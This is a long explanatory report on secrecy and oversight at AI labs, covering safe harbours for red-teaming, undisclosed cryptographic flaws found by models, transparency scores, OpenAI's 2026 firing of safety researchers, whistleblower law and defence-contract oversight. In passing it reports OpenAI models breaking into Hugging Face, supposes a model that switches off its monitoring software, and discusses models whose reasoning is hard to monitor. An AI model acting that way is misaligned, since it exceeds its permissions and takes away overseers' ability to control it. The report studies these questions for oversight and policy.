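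Cathedral had a stake in the results. It sells AI security tools, investors value it at $1.4 billion, and at least three federal agencies have hired it. Its founders are former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and the administration was in conflict with Anthropic over military and surveillance uses of Claude. But the flaws were real. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed the draft report at the Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Stamos had organised the June letter defending access to Anthropic's models, so he had no obvious wish to embarrass the company.

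Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access, told federal officials and stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. News reports mention no lawsuit. A tester who strictly followed the usual rules might never have found the way in, but a spy would have ignored those rules.

### A promise not to punish research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 22 colleagues, proposed to remedy this uncertainty by asking AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people over good-faith research, as long as the researchers followed its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. The paper called for both because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't continue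 their work without an account. Hundreds of researchers and others supported the idea in an open letter.

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could let suspended researchers appeal to an impartial reviewer. Vouching protects better against impostors, but it does little for the amateurs who find many of the ways around a model's safeguards, so they would have to rely on appeals.

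Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. Anthropic could have waived its own claims against Cathedral, but not those of the suppliers whose software the agents exploited. It also could not have stopped a prosecutor from bringing charges, although since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking. That policy is a poor fit for someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, because such bias is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

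Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering selected testers up to $15,000 for methods that defeat its safeguards across many dangerous subjects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. These measures mostly protect people whom a company has accepted as testers, or research within limits the company has set. A researcher who uses an ordinary account to study something the company doesn't want examined still has much less protection than Longpre and colleagues wanted.

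US copyright law adds another risk because it forbids breaking the digital locks on protected works. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI systems' trustworthiness, partly because it thought the obstacles to this research came more from companies' terms and account bans than from that law. Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

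### A discovery nobody outside can test

In July 2026, Anthropic published enough for outsiders to test its claims about cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how other people could check them. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only saves some work, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure it proves the right statement.

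The findings that came to light in December included nothing that outsiders could run. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of those agencies, the NSA, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

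*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings before Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves, on 5 December, as the companies that had found the weaknesses. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each had found them separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

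In between, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had come closest to providing an outside check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Outsiders had been unable to tell whether the American warning referred to Anthropic's 30 November papers on a newer kind of cryptography, and Whitehouse said it did not. He also said there was no immediate threat, and the centre kept its existing timetable, which says the most important British systems should switch to newer cryptography by the end of 2030.

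The confirmation came from a named official at a technically expert body in another country, so it is stronger evidence than the companies' own statements. But Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and it isn't clear whether British cryptographers reproduced the attack or reviewed someone else's analysis. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He spoke two days before the companies came forward, and he confirmed only that a discovery existed. He did not confirm that AI models had made it, that two labs had reached it separately, or that they had reported it promptly.

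The British centre belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence service that works closely with the NSA. Both services break codes as well as protect them, and a code-breaker can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. They may have handled this one properly, but they are not neutral judges of how much the public should learn.

The danger explains most of the secrecy. An attacker could use the method, and both companies gave up considerable prestige by not publishing it. The usual disclosure deadlines don't suit this case. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's wait before disclosing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years.

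The companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries, which is harder to justify. The date would help an attacker very little, and the public needs it to judge whether "promptly" meant days or months. Naming the affected algorithms would be riskier because it would show attackers where to look, but without the names people can't judge their own exposure. For example, Bitcoin users can't tell from the joint statement whether the kind of mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected.

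### Are the labs publishing less?

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company builds its main model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. The highest scores in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

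The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) put it at 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). The low 2025 average is therefore good evidence that disclosure was poor that year, but the 18-point drop is weaker evidence of how much it had worsened.

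This decline in transparency came before the violence of 2026, but theft was already a concern. That concern doesn't explain well what the companies left out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that they disclosed little or nothing about the environmental and social effects of their models. Information such as a data centre's water use would not help a thief. Secrecy about training data makes more sense as protection against competitors and copyright lawsuits.

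The differences between companies are larger than the change over time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and disclosed nothing about their training data or their models' risks. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they build their models. Corporate customers can demand answers before they buy, so commercial incentives probably do matter.

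Fear of theft could produce a similar pattern, since spies presumably care less about IBM's models than about OpenAI's. Midjourney is a useful test of that explanation because its image generator is not the most obvious target for a foreign army. Yet the company is among the most secretive the index has scored, and film studios are suing it over the material it trained on.

Labs' own safety findings are harder to count because outsiders don't know how many go unpublished. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects what current and former employees have said about unpublished work. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work is never published. A current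 employee replied in another discussion that the company publishes most of its research on the gravest risks. Researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish, though they weighed the effort involved.

The post's author accepts that labs have good reason to withhold some findings, such as working methods for defeating safeguards, and thinks lack of time probably explains why most of the rest go unpublished. Others cite reputation. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution, and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that their company had become wary of papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. These are anecdotes from a few people, but the motives they describe are embarrassment and competition, and hardly any involve an attacker.

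## Do measures against leaks silence whistleblowers?

Outsiders depend on a lab's employees for facts the company won't publish. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Two US lawmakers, Warren and Trahan, recalled in a letter to Sam Altman that Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee reported the test.

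A lab that fears theft usually forbids its staff to take confidential material outside the company without permission. The rule applies whatever their reasons, so an engineer who photographs a test report to warn a regulator breaks it just as a spy would. The company can't simply exempt people who mean well, because a spy would claim to mean well too.

Such a rule probably deters honest employees more than spies. An engineer fired over a leak loses her salary and perhaps valuable shares, and may struggle to find work at another lab, while a spy who works for a government still has another employer. Whistleblower laws partly solve this problem by protecting disclosures to certain recipients. A whistleblower may need only permission to show a document to California's attorney general, which would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

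### OpenAI's record before 2026

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman.

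Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign theft, and that the company had told him this memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. If his account is right, OpenAI used a rule against leaks to fire someone partly for warning that its security was weak.

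A month later, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. The threat of theft can't explain this promise, because separate confidentiality terms already covered OpenAI's secrets. The promise added a ban on unfavourable opinions, which would not help anyone steal those secrets.

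In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks, but noted that they gave few details. This makes the complaint harder to assess, though people bound by such agreements could hardly have given much detail.

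The signatories wanted companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They accepted that employees should try other channels before publishing anything confidential. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect employees enough, because those laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal.

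That summer, anonymous whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

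OpenAI's most serious dispute of this kind began on 1 September 2026, when The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. This matters because researchers look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought. They call a model "monitorable" if that text lets them follow its reasoning.

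According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni of describing its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The security team reportedly called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

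California law generally stops employers from demanding to see employees' personal messages. But it allows this when they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation, so OpenAI may well have been entitled to ask. An employee who refuses is likely to look guilty, but complying exposes any private conversations with a lawyer, a regulator or a reporter.

All three researchers had jobs that involved outsiders or sensitive information. Korbak studied monitorability and was the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

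OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Early reports said the information went to an unnamed outside safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that nobody outside the company yet knew exactly what they had shared or with whom.

### The researchers' letter

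A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking anything to The Information. They said they had no reason to, because the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

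Their explanations differ a good deal. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.

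Balesni had been discussing commitments on monitorability with people at other companies. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang's case doesn't obviously involve outsiders. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't, and the executive's messages appeared among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

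The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. It also asked for clear rules for working with such experts. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal", the authors wrote, everyone had to guess what was allowed.

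### OpenAI's reply

On 9 October, OpenAI answered on X that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

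OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three fired researchers had broken or how it protects staff who raise concerns. The memo says OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations.

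### Which facts are in dispute?

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation into how they handled information. Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR. OpenAI has neither publicly confirmed nor denied Wang's account of how she got into the executive's inbox.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree on whether anything confidential left the company. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. But Balesni did share documents, and his defence depends on whether he removed enough confidential material from them. An author who knows a subject well may think a paragraph is harmless when a competitor could learn from it, and a company may call almost anything confidential. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell which happened here.

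The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. People who work on sensitive subjects often use them to protect against hackers, but people hiding a leak use them too. If Korbak or Balesni discussed official business in those chats, OpenAI could legitimately complain that it could not check the record. The deleted messages might also have cleared Korbak and Balesni.

The reasons for the dismissals are just as unclear. Korbak says OpenAI cited his contacts with METR, but OpenAI's statement to Fortune did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. One of them may be wrong, or a manager may have given Korbak a reason that the company later did not want to repeat. A written explanation at the time would have settled the question.

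All three had campaigned for openness inside OpenAI, and in September they had posted in favour of slowing the most advanced AI development or about safety concerns. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that they believed the company had punished them for being outspoken. This is possible, but 394 OpenAI employees had taken a similar position by signing the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Korbak and colleagues. If OpenAI had wanted to punish that opinion, it could have chosen many other people, although these three also had unusually close ties to outside experts.

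The petition is also relevant to whether the dismissals frightened other staff, because it suggests that many employees felt able to disagree with the company before October, at least in a large group. The letter's claim that former colleagues have since become afraid to speak comes from people with a stake in the dispute. It is plausible, because dismissing three people without publicly explaining what they did wrong gives everyone else a reason to be careful. But the effect is hard to measure, since frightened employees and contented ones may both stay quiet.

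### Was OpenAI guarding against an enemy?

In its public explanations, OpenAI refers to sensitive information and trust but does not claim that a spy, a thief or a foreign government was involved. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, is the only recipient named in the reports of the Signal chats. OpenAI had itself let Redwood in for six days, along with METR, after the Hugging Face incident, so it evidently did not regard Redwood as an enemy. Its complaint seems to have been that staff passed on information without permission.

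The bugging case can't have prompted the investigation either, because OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room on 30 September, after its security team had begun asking for phones. OpenAI fired the researchers the next day, so the discovery could at most have made executives less forgiving. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, eight days after the dismissals, not a few weeks before them as Free Press Journal reported.

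Still, the information may have been worth stealing. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help a hacker, and a description of Astra's new technique could help a competitor or a foreign government build a similar model. A lab needs some rule against sharing such information even with friendly outsiders, because their phones may be easier to break into than the lab's own systems.

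External threats may therefore explain why OpenAI has the rule, but there is no public evidence that they led it to enforce the rule against these three people. A press article about a secret technique gave the company a commercial reason to find the source. The article was also embarrassing for a company that presents itself as careful, because it was about a model whose reasoning is less visible to people.

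### After the dismissals

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from members of Congress doesn't compel an answer in the way a subpoena would.

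California has put more pressure on OpenAI, though over a different matter. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to the company around the time of the dismissals. On 15 November he sued it, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, but documents and testimony could also reveal how the company treated employees who had warned about them.

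The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to limit what evaluators could see. OpenAI reached agreements in November with METR and with Apollo, Balesni's former organisation, so the worst of these fears did not come true. The terms of Apollo's pilot are narrow, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### Whom the law protects

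Each whistleblower law specifies who may speak, about what, and to whom. An employee can lose her job if her report doesn't meet all of these conditions.

| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of companies that train the most powerful models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or fix the problem |
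| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | Government bodies, the police, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | People who learned of the problem through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel, national authorities and the European AI Office; the public in some circumstances |
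| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | A manager, federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter by protecting employees who report dangers even when the company has broken no other law. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also give employees covered by the law an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and send monthly updates on the company's response to anyone who uses it.

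The law's definitions are narrow, however. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced how many employees the law protects. An engineer who maintains a lab's computers and happens to discover a serious danger may not qualify, because assessing such dangers isn't her job. She would then have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which protects her only if she suspects that someone has broken a law or regulation.

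Another limit of SB 53 is that it did not cover OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to make it stronger. The request deserves some credit, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking cooperative after its models had just broken into someone else's systems.

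European law is broader. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a reporting channel for people who work with the makers of general-purpose models. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange encrypted messages with the officials who handle the report. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to use the channel, but would find it much harder to get a European court to protect their job.

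The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover people throughout the United States. It would protect reports of weaknesses that let a foreign government steal a model, so it would have covered a memo like Aschenbrenner's. Whistleblowers can help a lab's security, since they may report weaknesses that a thief would use.

### One employee, four listeners

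Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model has repeatedly switched off the software that monitors it. The result is confidential. She believes the model could cause a catastrophe if the company keeps using it, and her job is to assess this kind of risk.

If she shows the result to her manager, SB 53 protects her. The manager is already entitled to see it, so no secret leaves the company. But the manager may do nothing. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives answered that testing needed to be quick to meet the release schedule, as Constantin recounts from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. A law against retaliation would have protected those two employees' jobs, but it wouldn't have required executives to act on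 their warning.

The researcher can also go to the state attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 protects that report too, and the company can't use a contract or an internal policy to stop her. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. If the danger she reports breaks no law, she may not have that immunity, even though SB 53 would still bar the company from firing her. The official may also need help understanding what she has found.

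An embedded evaluator would understand the result immediately. But no American law in the table protects her for showing it to one, because the evaluator is not a government official, her manager or a fellow employee. Whether she can speak depends on what the lab has agreed to. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to be candid with METR's embedded evaluators, so she could probably speak there without breaking any rule. At a lab with no such policy, the same conversation could end her career, and Korbak believes that his contacts with METR ended his job at OpenAI.

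The researcher takes the greatest risk if she gives the result to a reporter. SB 53 doesn't protect her, and the company could fire her and sue her for breach of contract. California's shield law lets a journalist refuse to name a source without being jailed for contempt, but it doesn't help if the company identifies her from its own computer logs. In the European Union she might have a defence, because the directive protects people who go public if authorities fail to act on a report, usually within three months, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent or obvious danger.

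Testifying officially is usually safer than talking privately to a reporter, because most whistleblower laws protect disclosures to public bodies. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) included a video about an Anthropic whistleblower who stood by a warning about AI in testimony.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, applied the same distinction to the OpenAI dismissals. Nolan quotes him as saying that California protects people who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protected what the three researchers had allegedly done, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that the lack of legal protection didn't make the dismissals right, and said he was withholding judgment until more facts emerged.

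There is a good argument for his position. Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can set up a group and call it a safety organisation, so a law that protected disclosures to all such groups would give spies a loophole. The argument is much weaker for an evaluator that the lab has already vetted and invited inside. The researchers may also have a claim under SB 53 that doesn't depend on Greenblatt or METR. If they warned managers of a danger grave enough for the law to cover, and those warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

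### What the labs promise their staff

Some labs have made promises that go beyond the law, mostly after embarrassing revelations. OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, five months after its exit agreements became public. The policy lets staff report to managers or an anonymous hotline and confirms that they may go to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

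Anthropic has made a clearer promise about criticism. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of its models, it committed not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Some of its earlier severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and in July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

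| | OpenAI's published policy | Anthropic's published commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal reports | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Public criticism on safety | Released former staff from its earlier ban | Promises not to discourage it through non-disparagement terms |
| Reports to government | Confirms the right | Not part of these commitments, though the law protects many such reports |
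| Confidential results shown to a reporter | No permission | No permission |

Both companies let staff criticise them but keep control of confidential information. An employee may therefore be free to write that a model is dangerous but not to publish the test result that would persuade anyone. The threat of theft justifies keeping details of how the company built the model confidential, but it hardly justifies withholding a finding that the model disobeys its operators.

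OpenAI's policy also doesn't resolve the problem that Korbak and Balesni describe, because they don't claim to have been reporting misconduct. They say their jobs required them to talk to outside experts about sensitive subjects. To have those conversations safely, employees need to know whom they may talk to, what they may share and who can approve an exception. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write this down. A written rule would also help the security team, since an employee who ignored it would find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding.

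## Did secrecy weaken oversight of defence contractors?

American defence contractors had to decide with whom their staff could share secrets long before three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down its rules. The companies that build stealth aircraft attract foreign spies, and they keep journalists, academics and campaigners almost completely away from their secret work. But federal law entitles certain government officials to inspect that work. How well this oversight works depends a good deal on when the officials get access and whether anyone acts on what they find.

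### Who may go in

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks who owns the company, whether foreigners can influence it, and whether its senior managers qualify for clearances. (Contractors that build nuclear weapons answer to the Department of Energy instead.) Each employee then needs a personal clearance and a "need to know", which means a work-related reason to see a particular secret.

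The overseers need clearances too, but the contractor neither chooses them nor pays them.

| Overseer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | How the company protects secrets | Put the company's clearance at risk |
| Defense Contract Audit Agency | The company's costs and bills | Advise the Pentagon to withhold or recover money |
| Department of Defense Inspector General | Waste, fraud and mismanagement | Subpoena documents and refer crimes to prosecutors |
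| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | What programmes cost and whether they work | Report to Congress and sue agencies that withhold records |
| Congress's defence committees | Any of these matters | Refuse money or change the law |

The strictest compartments are special access programmes, often called "black" programmes. Even an official with a top-secret clearance can't see a programme's documents unless its managers admit that official by name. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that auditors sometimes had to wait for this permission. The Air Force and Navy also used "carve-out" contracts, which removed a contractor's site from the Pentagon's regular security inspections. The number of these contracts grew from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. But the number of Pentagon audit and inspection bodies that reviewed special access programmes had also risen,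 from two to eight since 1978.

Keeping inspectors out may even have made the secrets less safe. Government inspectors checked Lockheed's ordinary classified documents twice a year, and GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) found that system well managed. But Lockheed managed its special access documents badly and couldn't account for some of them. GAO's *Information Security* (1987) examined Northrop, which was building a stealth bomber under special access rules. Both Northrop and the Pentagon audited the documents periodically, and Northrop's records of them were accurate, although the company needed to investigate missing documents better. Two companies are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that Lockheed's problem was a lack of inspections rather than special access itself.

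### The A-12

The A-12 Avenger II was a planned stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, and it was a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a development contract with a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The contractors had to pay any costs above the ceiling.

The A-12's contractors sent the Navy monthly figures on their progress. Analysts use such figures to calculate a cost performance index, the planned cost of the work finished so far divided by its actual cost. By December 1990 the A-12's index was 0.71, according to the Navy's comments in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work. At that rate, work budgeted at $4 billion would cost about $5.6 billion. The Navy expected the rate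 to get worse and forecast a cost of $7.5 billion. An analyst with permission to read the reports could see the trouble coming without understanding stealth.

Three warnings reached officials before the contractors admitted that they would break the ceiling.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Forecast above the ceiling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | $200 million | The programme manager gave his superiors a lower estimate |
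| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million | The comptroller's office withdrew the draft after senior officials disagreed |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, the Pentagon's head of cost management | At least $1 billion | The head of acquisition relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors |

Christle's office normally reviewed the figures on large contracts and often found problems before the armed services reported them. Abba, who worked for Christle, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that secrecy denied the office its routine oversight of the A-12. The Defense Secretary's staff had been receiving the contractors' reports every quarter, but held them under special access rules. Christle first saw the reports on 26 March 1990, because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered a review of four aircraft programmes and one of his acquisition officials wanted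 cost figures. Christle reached his estimate within a day or two.

Because of secrecy, Christle had come to the A-12 late, and this counted against him. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, considered him very knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, and did not press the estimate on Cheney.

On 26 April Cheney told Congress that the programme could finish within its ceiling. On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors announced that they would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft would fly late and miss some of its specifications. The Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. By then the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion, according to GAO.

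Secrecy also hindered oversight in smaller ways. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the Navy's headquarters never received a standard oversight report on the A-12 because the software that produced it ran on a computer in a building without clearance. In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost experts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth and had to hand over their notes for a security check. The company lost one set, then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The procedure seems to have followed the rules, but the inspector general objected to any arrangement that gives a contractor control over its overseers' work, and warned that a company could use security as a pretext for suppressing bad news.

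### How much was secrecy to blame?

Two of the three warnings came from people who already had access to the figures, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The Navy's inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. Government auditors and contract managers worked at both plants but did not carry out some required checks. Later audits found that the government had overpaid the contractors by $227 million.

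Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, alongside protective Navy officials, a bureaucracy reluctant to challenge its superiors, and optimistic contractors. The contractors had a financial reason to be optimistic, because an official cost forecast above the contract ceiling would reduce their progress payments. When the government accepted such a forecast in August 1990, it cut later payments by about a tenth. One admiral, told in May that costs would probably exceed the ceiling, did not want to take the problem to his superior without a solution.

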